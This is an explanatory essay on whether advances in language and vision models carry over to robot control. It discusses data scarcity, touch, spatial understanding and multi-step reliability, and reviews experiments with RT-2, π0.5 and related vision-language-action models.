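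The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, spread in the same way. Google researchers introduced it for translation in 2017. For each token, the network calculates how relevant every other token is and mixes in their information in proportion to that relevance. The tokens don't have to be words. In 2020 another Google team cut photographs into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, and fed them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. With enough training images, it matched or beat the best vision networks of the older type.

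*Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (Lambert, 2023) traces a sequence of robotics projects at Google. QT-Opt (November 2018) used deep learning by trial and error to handle objects. RT-1 (December 2022) controlled a robot with a transformer. RT-2 (July 2023) used a fine-tuned vision-language model that took in the camera images and the command directly, replacing components that RT-1 had used to process images for robot control. In this sequence, the transformer reached robot control about five years after it was applied to translation and two years after it was applied to photographs.

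Progress in these fields looks more like the result of a shared cause with different delays than like separate histories. But researchers can adopt a method without getting much from it. Brooks agrees that end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output, improved speech recognition, but he objects to using it everywhere. He gives the example of cars whose developers leave out simple, well-known ways to calculate the time until a collision. Lambert was impressed by Google's robots but still expected "slow burns like autonomous vehicles", with robots gradually getting better at particular jobs. He thought moving a robot to a new environment was harder than getting a language model to work in a new language.

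The successes are also easier to remember than the failures. Deep learning also spread to radiology, but a prominent 2016 forecast that it would outperform radiologists within five years did not come true. In games such as Go, a program can generate as many practice matches as its computing power allows, which a physical robot cannot do. So the spread of deep learning shows that methods often transfer between fields and can transfer to robotics, but not that robots will benefit as much as translation did.

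Language models took decades to develop. Brooks starts their history with a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943. The type of artificial neuron that developers still use dates from 1960, image recognition with deep networks from 2012, and today's language models from about a decade later. Researchers declared the approach dead several times. In 1991, Moravec listed neural nets and massive parallelism among five fashionable methods that had produced simple robot demonstrations and then failed on real problems. Someone at the time could have used those failures to make a strong historical argument against neural nets, but today's language models are neural networks that run on massively parallel chips.

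Research was gradual in both language and robotics, so a long history of slow work does not distinguish the two. Measured ability sometimes jumped, as it did in self-driving between the 2004 and 2005 DARPA races. In driving, deployment lagged behind ability by well over a decade.

### How much can one infer from the record?

An argument from history depends on which past cases one treats as comparable, the *reference class*. At least three are plausible here, and they give different answers:

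- Dated promises about general-purpose robots and driverless cars. Nearly all of them failed.
- Programs that beat people at one task and led to wider expectations. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its Watson system won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Little of what people then predicted for AI came true on schedule.
- Fields in which researchers tried deep neural networks after 2012. Several of these improved quickly.

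Each of these arguments has a flaw. Progress can carry over and still arrive ten years later than promised. IBM designed Deep Blue only for chess, so it had no weights or general training recipe for roboticists to reuse. Any list of fields that deep learning transformed is likely to overrepresent its successes.

The number of independent cases is also smaller than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n attempts. For 18 failures out of 18 on Brooks's chart, this gives 1/20, or 5%. But the rule assumes that the attempts are independent apart from sharing the same unknown success rate. These executives made their predictions in the same few years, about the same technology, while watching the same competitors. If every pair of n cases has a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as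 n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ set to 0.5 purely for illustration, the 18 predictions are equivalent to about 1.9 independent cases, and the rule gives roughly 26%. Both figures estimate only the chance that an executive's deadline is met.

The older cases also do little to show which view is right. In 1991, a better chess program could not have helped a robot arm under either view, because their methods had almost nothing in common. That reason for separate progress no longer applies once researchers can use the same architecture, or even the same weights, for text and movement.

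The failed self-driving forecasts of the late 2010s are probably the best historical evidence for the narrow view. Developers already had a common method in deep networks, which could recognise pedestrians and road signs, but complete self-driving still took far longer than they expected. However, driving is only one field, and it demands extreme reliability. This evidence also predates developers being able to start from large VLMs, so it is better evidence about method transfer than about weight transfer.

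Lambert points out that Moravec's paradox is based on observation rather than theory. The dates of past failures don't show why robotics lagged. It may have lagged mainly because it lacked a method for learning from large amounts of data, in which case the gap should now shrink. But if the cause was a lack of suitable data or suitable bodies, the gap could persist however good language models become.

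## Why might skill with text and images not carry over to robots?

People who expect robotics to stay behind usually give one of four reasons: robots have too little data to learn from, they lack a sense of touch, language models understand physical space poorly, and physical work demands more reliability than conversation does. These reasons have different implications for transfer. A shortage of robot data would make knowledge learned from text and images more valuable, but if a model had learned nothing useful about space, a robot could use little of what it knew.

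### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years of reading comes from an editorial in the journal Science Robotics. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, credits the idea of converting training data into reading or viewing time to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The editorial gives only the result, but the calculation for text is easy to reconstruct. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and an English token averages about 0.75 words, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024). Goldberg supplied the reading speed, 238 words a minute, in an interview for The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025). Then:

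- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion words ÷ 238 words a minute = about 47 billion minutes
- 47 billion minutes ÷ 525,960 minutes a year = about 90,000 years

This estimate assumes non-stop reading. At eight hours a day, the reading would take about 270,000 years. The estimate also depends on the model, since the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, released a year earlier, would take only about 12,000 years to read non-stop.

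Robot data has to pair video with a record of how each motor moved, and the web contains almost none of it. Companies mostly produce it by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. Eight hours of teleoperation yields eight hours of data, Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. The largest robot data set he knew of contained about one year of data.

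He admitted on the podcast that he was exaggerating to make a point. The forecast assumes that companies will never collect data any faster. If they collected one year's worth in the first year and doubled the amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year.

It also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model needs hours of text, but nobody knows the actual ratio. Goldberg thinks robots will need more, because he considers their problem more complex. Dwarkesh Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole* gives a reason to think they could need far less. By his estimate, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while the leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. That same person can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. So the data shortage is partly due to inefficient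 learning. People can learn to use the arm quickly because they already know a great deal about objects and movement, and Levine expects web pretraining to supply this kind of knowledge.

### Ways to close the gap

Simulation already supplies much of the data for some kinds of robot. Goldberg grants that robots can practise walking, flying and even backflips in simulation and then do them in reality. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on exactly where a gripper touches an object, how both surfaces deform, and how friction varies with microscopic roughness. Engineers can't measure these things well enough to model them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Researchers at Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital that simulation alone cannot prepare a model for the complexities of the physical world.

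Yet one of Goldberg's own successes relied on artificial data. His group took digital models of 10,000 objects, generated 6 million example grasps, added noise, and trained a network called Dex-Net to choose where to grip. The robot could then pick almost anything out of a bin, including visitors' car keys. But when Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, applied the method to parcel sorting, many of the parcels were loose bags, which the laboratory had hardly tested and nobody had thought to include in the artificial data. If a suction cup lands on a fold in a bag, the fold opens as the arm lifts, and the bag falls.

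Video of people is plentiful by comparison. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of which shows people cooking, folding laundry or doing other things with their hands. But he says researchers can't reliably recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional images, and he doesn't expect them to solve this soon. A robot model might still learn something from video without exact movements, such as the order of steps in a task.

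A third source of data is robots already in commercial use. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four calendar years. This data is high-quality and covers real objects, but it is only about 0.02% of 100,000 years, and it all comes from sorting parcels.

How far could these sources go together? The robotics newsletter It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* works through an optimistic case. It assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second, about twice the rate at which a person reads: *LLMersion* (2026), a paper on language tutoring, converts 238 words a minute to 5.3 tokens a second. One robot would need more than 6,000 years of continuous work to match Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens. The newsletter multiplies this by ten, because no robot does something informative every second, and rounds up to 70,000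 robot-years. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, and that simulation and human video each cut the remaining need by a factor of ten:

70,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years

The newsletter estimates that such a project would cost about a billion dollars, but acknowledges that the time required depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. The two factors of ten multiply only if robots learn different things from simulation and video. If they learn the same things from both, the project takes 7 years, and if neither shows them how their grippers interact with objects, it takes 70. Matching Llama 3 instead of Llama 2 multiplies each figure by 7.5, so the range runs from under a year to more than 500 years. The robots would also have to do varied tasks in varied places, while most robots at work today repeat one task in one place. A reader commented below the article that each type of robot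 might need its own 2 trillion tokens.

Goldberg proposes starting with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which includes methods developed long before modern AI. Inverse kinematics, for example, calculates the joint angles that will put a gripper at a chosen point, and a Kalman filter combines noisy sensor readings into a running estimate of where something is. Engineers can test and replace each part separately. In Goldberg's plan, companies combine these methods with learned ones until a robot is reliable enough to sell. The robot then collects data as it works, which improves its performance and helps it learn a related skill, as when Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them. He says he has been told that Waymo combines conventional and learned methods in a similar way.

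This is also how Ambi makes its products, so Goldberg is recommending his own company's approach. His position is more moderate than "100,000 years" suggests. He accepts that large learned models will eventually overtake conventional engineering and produce general-purpose robots, but he doesn't expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years.

### The Science Robotics debate

Roboticists disagree about how far they can get with more data. Goldberg moderated a debate on the question at a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) turned it into an article, *Data will solve robotics and automation*. *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes the positions of six speakers.

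Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for training robots on data. Rus said that nobody can write equations for tasks such as folding laundry, so robots have to learn them from experience. Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program. Language models similarly gained abilities that nobody had specifically taught them when they were trained on larger data sets.

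Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that robotics differs from vision and language because real data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Frank Park of Seoul National University wanted robots to start from known principles of motion and force instead of learning them. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining such principles with learning, and gave examples of robots trained only on raw data struggling with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

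This dispute was different from the one between the narrow view and the transfer view. Even Tedrake, who sided with data, said that applying pretrained language models directly to robots is not enough, and that robots need sensors for force, motion and touch. His position supports method transfer, since he expects the recipe that worked for language to work on robot data. It implies less about what a model can bring from the web. Someone who agrees with Billard that robot data is scarce has a good reason to want weight transfer. Even if the data gap delayed general-purpose robots for decades, that would not show that language models contribute nothing to them.

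### Touch and force

Brooks objects that nobody can record touch the way people record speech or pictures, and this is harder to answer with more of the same data. He thinks touch lacks the kind of methods that speech recognition uses to prepare sound for learning. Before learning begins, software boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this came from telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

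Brooks uses two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much hands depend on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she takes four times as long, fumbling repeatedly and failing to pick up a match that has fallen on the table. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings in the fingers detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip.

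A camera records none of these signals, so Brooks thinks that Figure and Tesla, which in 2025 planned to train humanoids largely on video of people at work, were collecting the wrong data. Teleoperation only partly solves the problem. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that the operator usually cannot feel the forces at the robot's wrist and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson guesses that this gives a precision of one to three centimetres, which is enough for handling a towel.

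The match experiment also shows that touch is not strictly necessary, because the woman eventually lit the match. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, which gave her much more information than a camera would.

Robot surgery is a better counterexample, from Goldberg, who agrees with Brooks about most things. For many years, surgeons operated remote-controlled robots that gave them no sense of touch. Using very simple grippers, they could still sew wounds and remove an appendix because they judged the forces by watching the tissue deform. On The Investor's Podcast, Goldberg called this evidence that robots might manage complex handling with cameras alone. It does show that pictures can contain enough information for delicate work. But the surgeons' lifetime of experience with touch helped them interpret the pictures, and Goldberg expects teaching a program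 to do this to be extremely difficult.

More recent evidence comes from robots attempting a set of everyday challenges proposed by Holson, which Brooks cites as examples of what humanoids would have to do. In one, the robot hangs up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and in another it cleans peanut butter off its own hand. Physical Intelligence later reported that its robots had completed the hardest task in three of the five categories and the second-hardest in the other two. It said the hardest tasks in those two were physically impossible for its robot, one of them only because the robot lacked a metal tool. The company fine-tuned its existing model, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks.

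These are the company's own results, and it calls them initial solutions, so they provide little evidence about reliability. They suggest that current training methods can achieve more than Brooks's argument implies. But the company collected new data for each task, which is consistent with his complaint that impressive demonstrations with robot hands rarely generalise to other tasks.

Brooks doesn't regard the obstacle as permanent. He praises a project by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand rigidly attached. The person's finger movements drive the robot's fingers, whose sensors record what they touch. If researchers could collect large amounts of such data, they could train on it with methods from language modelling. If the touch argument is correct, robots can't learn the feel of a task from web pages and videos that never recorded it. A robot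 could still use a VLM to determine what a match is and which end to strike, but it would need other data to learn how firmly to hold the match.

The argument also has little relevance to self-driving because, as Goldberg points out, a car has to avoid touching other objects, while a hand has to touch them.

### Physical understanding

Another objection is that language models learn about the physical world only from descriptions. Scientific American compares them to people who have read every book about sailing and never left dry land. The magazine also reports an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, that a four-year-old has taken in vastly more information through the eyes than a language model gets from its training text.

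The size of the gap between a language model's training data and what a child takes in depends on how one counts. At roughly four bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 63 million seconds by the age of four, and would have to take in about one megabyte a second to match the model. That is close to the data rate of a high-definition video stream. If one counts every signal that leaves the eye, the child may take in far more, but much of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier. The kind of data probably matters more than the amount, because a child can push a cup and see what happens, whereas text mostly describes events that somebody found worth writing down. LeCun's preferred remedy is to train models to predict what will happen in the world, which is the idea behind world models.

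Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet data set, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. In a passage quoted in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*, she writes that even the best models that take images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating an object.

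The caption "a cup next to a plate" is true whether the two are five or fifteen centimetres apart, so training on captions does little to teach a model to judge the distance. A robot reaching for the cup needs the distance to within about a centimetre. This could help explain why Zhang and colleagues found that a VLM's general ability was a poor predictor of its success with a robot.

In its strongest form, Li's objection implies that pretrained weights contain nothing that helps a robot act in space, so transferring them wouldn't help at all. The matched ablation by Lin and colleagues is evidence against that version. Their pretrained copy did far better than the untrained one on tabletop tasks that required locating and moving objects, although only in simulation. A model may also contain spatial information that it can't express in words. It may answer badly when asked for a distance,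 but an action model trained on top of it can still use any information about position in its inner layers. Li was also describing the models of nearly a year ago.

The objection is more plausible in a weaker form, in which a robot learns what things are and what people do with them from web pretraining, but has to learn precise geometry from robot data. Weight transfer would then help, but better captions and more text would add less and less.

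Li's company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes, so she has a commercial reason to emphasise what language models lack. In July 2026 it announced it was buying SceniX, and in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss how simulation could help train robots and why this training may have to differ from that of language models. Even if she is right, the transfer view could still be partly correct. Models that generate scenes owe a good deal to progress in image generation, so her approach would bring that progress into robotics while bypassing language.

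### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps and the robot completes each with probability p, regardless of what happened in the earlier steps. The chance that it completes the whole task is pⁿ, which falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

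A demonstration of a single step can therefore look nearly perfect although the robot would fail at a long job four times in ten.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose a robot's camera is perfectly aligned in half of all runs, where no step fails, and slightly off in the other half, where 2% of steps fail. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the robot now completes 50 steps in 68% of runs, because the failures are concentrated in the runs with the misaligned camera. Dependence can also make failure more likely, as when a robot sets a box down slightly crooked and then has a harder time placing the next one on top.

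Error recovery matters more. If the robot notices and repairs a fraction r of its failed steps, the effective success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) · r

If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and repairs 90% of its failures, it gets past each step 99.9% of the time, and its chance of completing 50 steps is 95%, up from 61% without repairs. If it repairs only half of its failures, the chance is 78%. This is why Tedrake's observation about recovery is important, since a robot that learns to correct itself may improve more on long tasks than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes. But some failures break something and can't be repaired. If one failure in five is like this, even a robot that repairs all the others will complete 50 steps only about 90% of the time.

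A chatbot's user can discard a bad answer before acting on it, but a robot's user often can't catch a mistake before it happens. A household robot that handled 500 objects a day with 99% success would mishandle five of them daily. At 99.9%, it would mishandle one every two days. Most owners would accept either error rate if the robot were handling towels, but they probably wouldn't accept even the lower one for wine glasses.

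Parcel sorting can also tolerate some mistakes. Goldberg writes that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. If the company's 22 years of data cover the same 100 million packages, each machine handles roughly 500 packages an hour and would drop under 1% of them. That is good enough for a commercial product because a dropped parcel is usually undamaged and a person can step in.

Errors compound in software work as well as in robotics. A language model that works on a program for hours has to get many steps right in a row, yet METR's time horizons for software still doubled every few months. But a model working on software can easily run tests, undo a change and try again thousands of times. Robots have fewer chances to do this, so they would probably become reliable more slowly even if they started from equally good models.

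That is a reason to expect late products, not a lack of transfer. Suppose that starting from a VLM raises a robot's success rate per step from 95% to 99%. Its chance of completing a 50-step task then rises from about 8% to 61%. That is a very large gain from pretraining, but hardly anyone would buy a robot that fails 39% of the time.

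## What does pretraining on web text and images add to a robot controller?

Most companies that train robots with large models now build vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models (VLMs) trained further on robot data. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this approach to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. It is the clearest case of weight transfer in robotics. Ablations suggest that web pretraining helps a lot with unfamiliar objects and instructions, but it has supplied few new movements, and starting with a stronger VLM doesn't reliably produce a better robot controller.

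### From a VLM to a moving arm

Building and using a VLA takes roughly five steps:

1. Developers choose a VLM whose weights already connect a word such as "strawberry" with what strawberries look like.
2. People teleoperate robots through tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instruction, the positions of the joints and the commands the robot received.
3. Developers convert those commands into a format the model can output.
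4. They continue training the model until it can predict the operator's commands from the images and the instruction.
5. In use, the robot sends the model an image and an instruction, carries out the movement that comes back, sends a new image, and repeats.

The fourth step is imitation learning, and its objective closely resembles the one for text. Training maximises the average of

log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H | oₜ, ℓ)

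where ℓ is the instruction, oₜ is what the sensors record at time t, and aₜ to aₜ₊H are the movements the operator made next. π is the probability the model assigns to those movements. Nothing in this formula measures whether the task succeeded, so the model learns to move as its operators did, whether or not that was the best way to do the job.

### RT-2

In March 2023 Google announced PaLM-E, a vision-language model (VLM) that could take an image of a scene and write a command such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model then turned the command into movement. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed the second model and trained two Google VLMs, PaLM-E and PaLI-X, to output movements directly. The robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. According to Understanding AI, operators guided the robots through more than 130,000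 demonstrations.

RT-2 writes each movement as eight whole numbers. One indicates whether to stop, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, and one sets how far the gripper opens. RT-2 divides the range of each quantity except the stop command into 256 equal bins. Suppose the gripper can move up to 5 cm in either direction along each axis at every update. Each position bin would then be about 0.4 mm wide. In the output "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", the 128 would mean almost no sideways movement, the 91 about 1.4 cm backwards, and the 241 about 4.4 cm upwards.

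The two VLMs needed no new weights for this. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, and the researchers reassigned PaLM-E's 256 least-used tokens. During robot training they kept mixing in the original web data, a method they call *co-fine-tuning*. Web data made up about half of the examples for PaLI-X and a third for PaLM-E.

The researchers ran about 6,000 trials on real robots and compared RT-2 with its predecessor, RT-1, which had learned from the same demonstrations but had not started from a VLM. On tasks similar to those in training, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time, and the two main versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1's average fell to 32%, while both versions of RT-2 reached 62%. Web pretraining therefore made a visible difference only in unfamiliar conditions, where it was large, as Levine's argument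 about prior knowledge would predict.

Another set of tests used instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the robot data. In the best-known example, the robot faced photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg and had to move a can of Coke to Swift's. Hausman, who worked on RT-2 at Google, told Understanding AI that this was when the approach "clicked", because Swift wasn't in any of the robot data. But with 15 attempts each, five for each celebrity, the larger RT-2 model succeeded only 8 times (53%) and RT-1 succeeded 3 times. Across all the tests of this kind, which also involved symbols, arithmetic, logos and instructions in other languages, the larger model averaged 60% success and RT-1 17%.

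The VLM's training also affected which of these tasks the robot could do. The PaLM-E version had fewer than a quarter as many weights as the largest PaLI-X version and did much worse with symbols, 36% against 82%. But it did better at instructions that required arithmetic, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one. Brohan and colleagues attribute its advantage in arithmetic to PaLM-E's training data, since PaLI-X was trained mostly on images.

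Hausman also called RT-2 a "pretty pathetic demonstration" of what robots could do. The largest version, with 55 billion weights, was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second over the network. A version with 5 billion weights produced about five a second. Understanding AI puts the ideal at about 50 a second. The publication also describes a video in which the gripper grabs a strawberry and lurches back and forth for several seconds before barely getting it into the bowl.

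### From RT-2 to π0.5

Physical Intelligence addressed the speed problem with *action chunking*, in which the model produces up to 50 successive movements at once. At 50 movements a second, one pass through the network can cover a full second. The company's first model, π0 (2024), used flow matching in its action expert to generate these chunks.

Its successor, π0.5, combines the two ways of representing movement. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), training begins with an ordinary web-trained VLM. Software then compresses the robot's movements into tokens, which keeps this stage simple and efficient and lets the model learn from robot recordings, captions and questions about images in the same format. In the last stage, the developers add the action expert, which uses continuous values for finer and faster control, and train the model for household work by robots on wheels.

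In use, π0.5 first writes itself a short instruction and then moves:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(s | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, s)

The model first chooses a subtask ("pick up the plate") based on the overall task ("clean the kitchen") and what the robot observes. It then chooses the movements based on the subtask and the same observation. One network does both steps, but each step can benefit from different training data. Captions and written instructions can help it decide that the plate comes next, while recordings of other robots can help it pick the plate up.

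This is the model that tidied unfamiliar homes in sequences of 10 to 15 minutes. About 400 hours of its data came from wheeled robots in real homes. In the first phase of robot training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources. Those sources include robots fixed to tables, laboratory recordings and labelled subtasks as well as web data, so the web's share was smaller than 97.6%.

Black and colleagues also trained a version of π0.5 without web data in the training mix. It did not do significantly worse on household tasks overall, but it did when instructions involved unfamiliar objects. Both versions started from a vision-language model already trained on web data, so the comparison measures only the value of continuing to train on that data, not how well π0.5 would work if it had never learned from the web.

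### What happens without the web-trained weights

Several groups have trained the same network from random weights to find out. The table sets their results beside the simulated experiment by Lin and colleagues:

| Experiment | Starting from random weights | Starting from a VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Brohan and colleagues, real robots in unfamiliar conditions, 5 billion weights | 9% | 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, long tabletop tasks in simulation | 66.6% | 92.4% |
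| Zhang and colleagues, SimplerEnv simulation, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 15.8% | 48.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SimplerEnv simulation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.2% | 46.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SimplerEnv simulation, PaliGemma | 14.5% | 55.3% |

The transfer gains range from about 26 to 41 percentage points. On Calvin, another simulated benchmark, a robot gets a sequence of five tasks in a scene with unfamiliar colours. Zhang and colleagues found that models that started from a VLM completed 3.5 to 4.1 tasks on average, while the same networks with random starting weights completed 1.1 to 1.8.

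These gains are large, but the five-billion-weight network that started from random numbers was a weak baseline. It succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar conditions, while RT-1, with only 35 million weights, succeeded in 32%. A very large network apparently can't learn well from robot data alone. The web-trained network of the same size beat that baseline by 33 points but beat RT-1 by only about 10. The largest RT-2 model beat RT-1 by about 30 points, but it had roughly 1,600 times as many weights and needed a data centre. So web pretraining makes it possible to use large networks with modest amounts of robot data, and part of the benefit comes from the size of the network.

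The published comparisons also don't show how the gain changes with more robot data. *PriorVLA* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer about pretraining in general. It compares ordinary fine-tuning of π0.5 with a method that protects what the model had already learned. On simulated tasks in unfamiliar conditions, the protected version was 11 points better with small or moderate amounts of new data and 6 points better with a lot. In familiar conditions, its advantage fell from 12 points to slightly below zero as the amount of new data grew. Earlier learning helped most when data for the new task was scarce. But π0.5 had learned from robot data as well as web data, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

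### Does a stronger VLM make a better robot?

In Google's tests, the co-fine-tuned version of RT-2 with 5 billion weights succeeded 44% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, and the one with 55 billion weights succeeded 63% of the time. Brohan and colleagues concluded that robotics could benefit directly from better vision-language models.

A later comparison of nine VLMs by Zhang and colleagues had less consistent results. On Calvin, models that were better at answering questions about images were also better at controlling the robot, and the Qwen models led. The researchers found no apparent relationship on two other simulated benchmarks, SimplerEnv and Libero. Kosmos-2, an older model and the smallest tested, scored highest on SimplerEnv at 60.4%, while the largest, a Qwen model with 31 billion weights, scored lowest at 44.8%. Size didn't help much on Calvin either, where the best result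 came from a Qwen model with only 2 billion weights.

The SimplerEnv ranking is less conclusive than it may seem. Each model had 24 attempts at each of four tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Kosmos-2 also leads only because of one task, stacking a cube, which it did in 7 of 24 attempts. Of the other eight models, one succeeded once and the rest never did. On the remaining three tasks, Kosmos-2 averaged 71% and the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL averaged 78%. The results are good evidence that a VLM's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it will control a robot, but they don't show that weaker models make better controllers.

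Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL further to point at locations, estimate distances or answer questions about robot recordings. The VLM improved at these exercises, by about 15 to 60% on the tests they report, but none of the resulting robot controllers did better on Calvin than the one built from the unmodified VLM. Training it to generate depth maps didn't help either. Extra training on spatial questions ought to have helped if VLMs fall short because they judge space poorly, as Fei-Fei Li argues, but answering a question about a distance seems to be a different skill from using that distance to move.

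The vision encoder was the weak point. Keeping it fixed during robot training cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the Calvin benchmark from 4.1 completed tasks to 2.8, and PaliGemma's from 3.5 to 0.5. Keeping the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) fixed made almost no difference.

Encoders trained on photographs may not cope well with simulated images. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a VLM to predict robot movements from real photographs, then used it to build a controller and kept the encoder fixed. The controller's success rate on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder had been updated during the movement training, but only to 28.0% when just the language part had been updated. The encoder needed information about movement that it had not learned from ordinary captions and questions.

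Other groups have reached similar conclusions about vision. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tested π0.5 in simulation with cameras in unfamiliar positions. They left the model's weights alone and learned only how to stretch and shift the encoder's output:

F̂ = (1 + γ) · F + β

F is a list of numbers describing part of the image, and γ and β each contain one adjustable value for every number in F. The correction has about 4,000 adjustable values in total, which the researchers fitted with one demonstration per task. It raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. The model could evidently still perform the movements, but a different camera angle had distorted the information they depended on. A robot that fails after someone moves its camera may therefore need a small visual correction rather than new skills.

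### New objects and new movements

Brohan and colleagues did not expect web data to give RT-2 new movements, and they found that it didn't. The robot could move a can to a new place because it already knew how to pick up a can and put it down. When the model wrote a short plan first, it could choose a rock as an improvised hammer. But it did poorly at using tools, wiping with a towel, folding, and gripping objects by a handle. When RT-2 had to push objects unlike the blocks in its training data, it correctly went to a pen, but the pen then rolled off the table.

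The distinction is somewhat blurred. A robot that recognises a mug can reuse a grasp it learned with a cup, which may look like a new skill. A model can also combine familiar movements in a new order. But an entirely new movement, such as wringing out a cloth, usually requires more teleoperation.

Training a VLA on a new movement can also damage what it learned earlier, because fine-tuning changes the weights that store knowledge from the web and from earlier robot data. This is probably why RT-2 benefited from co-fine-tuning, which uses web data alongside robot data. In unfamiliar conditions, the 55-billion-weight model had a success rate of 63% with co-fine-tuning and 52% when fine-tuned only on robot data.

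Guo and colleagues approached the same problem by keeping a frozen copy of the original action expert and training a second copy that can draw on it while learning the new task. On eight real-world tasks, this model succeeded 81% of the time in familiar conditions and 57% when the researchers changed the lighting, background, table height or object positions. With only ten demonstrations per task, the rates were 48% and 32%, compared with 24% and 10% for π0.5 after ordinary fine-tuning.

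### Learning from videos of people

Human video could be a cheaper source of movement data than teleoperation, if a model could translate the movements of a person's hands into those of a robot's grippers. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025). People wore a camera on the head, and in some recordings on each wrist, while they repeated a task. Software reconstructed the three-dimensional positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers then treated the person as another kind of robot and trained π0.5 to predict the path of the hands in the same way as it predicts the path of grippers. They left out the opening and closing of the hand because it was too hard to measure, so the model had to learn that from robot data.

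They built four test scenarios. In each, robot recordings covered a similar task, but only the human videos contained the part that was new:

| Scenario | What only the human videos showed | Score without human videos | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home where the test took place | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser | The home where the test took place | 25% | 50% |
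| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The robot could already put eggs into cartons, but without the human videos it placed them in either carton more or less at random. Three to five hours of human video per task produced these gains. Human video worked about as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot for the eggs and the dresser, but considerably worse for clearing the table.

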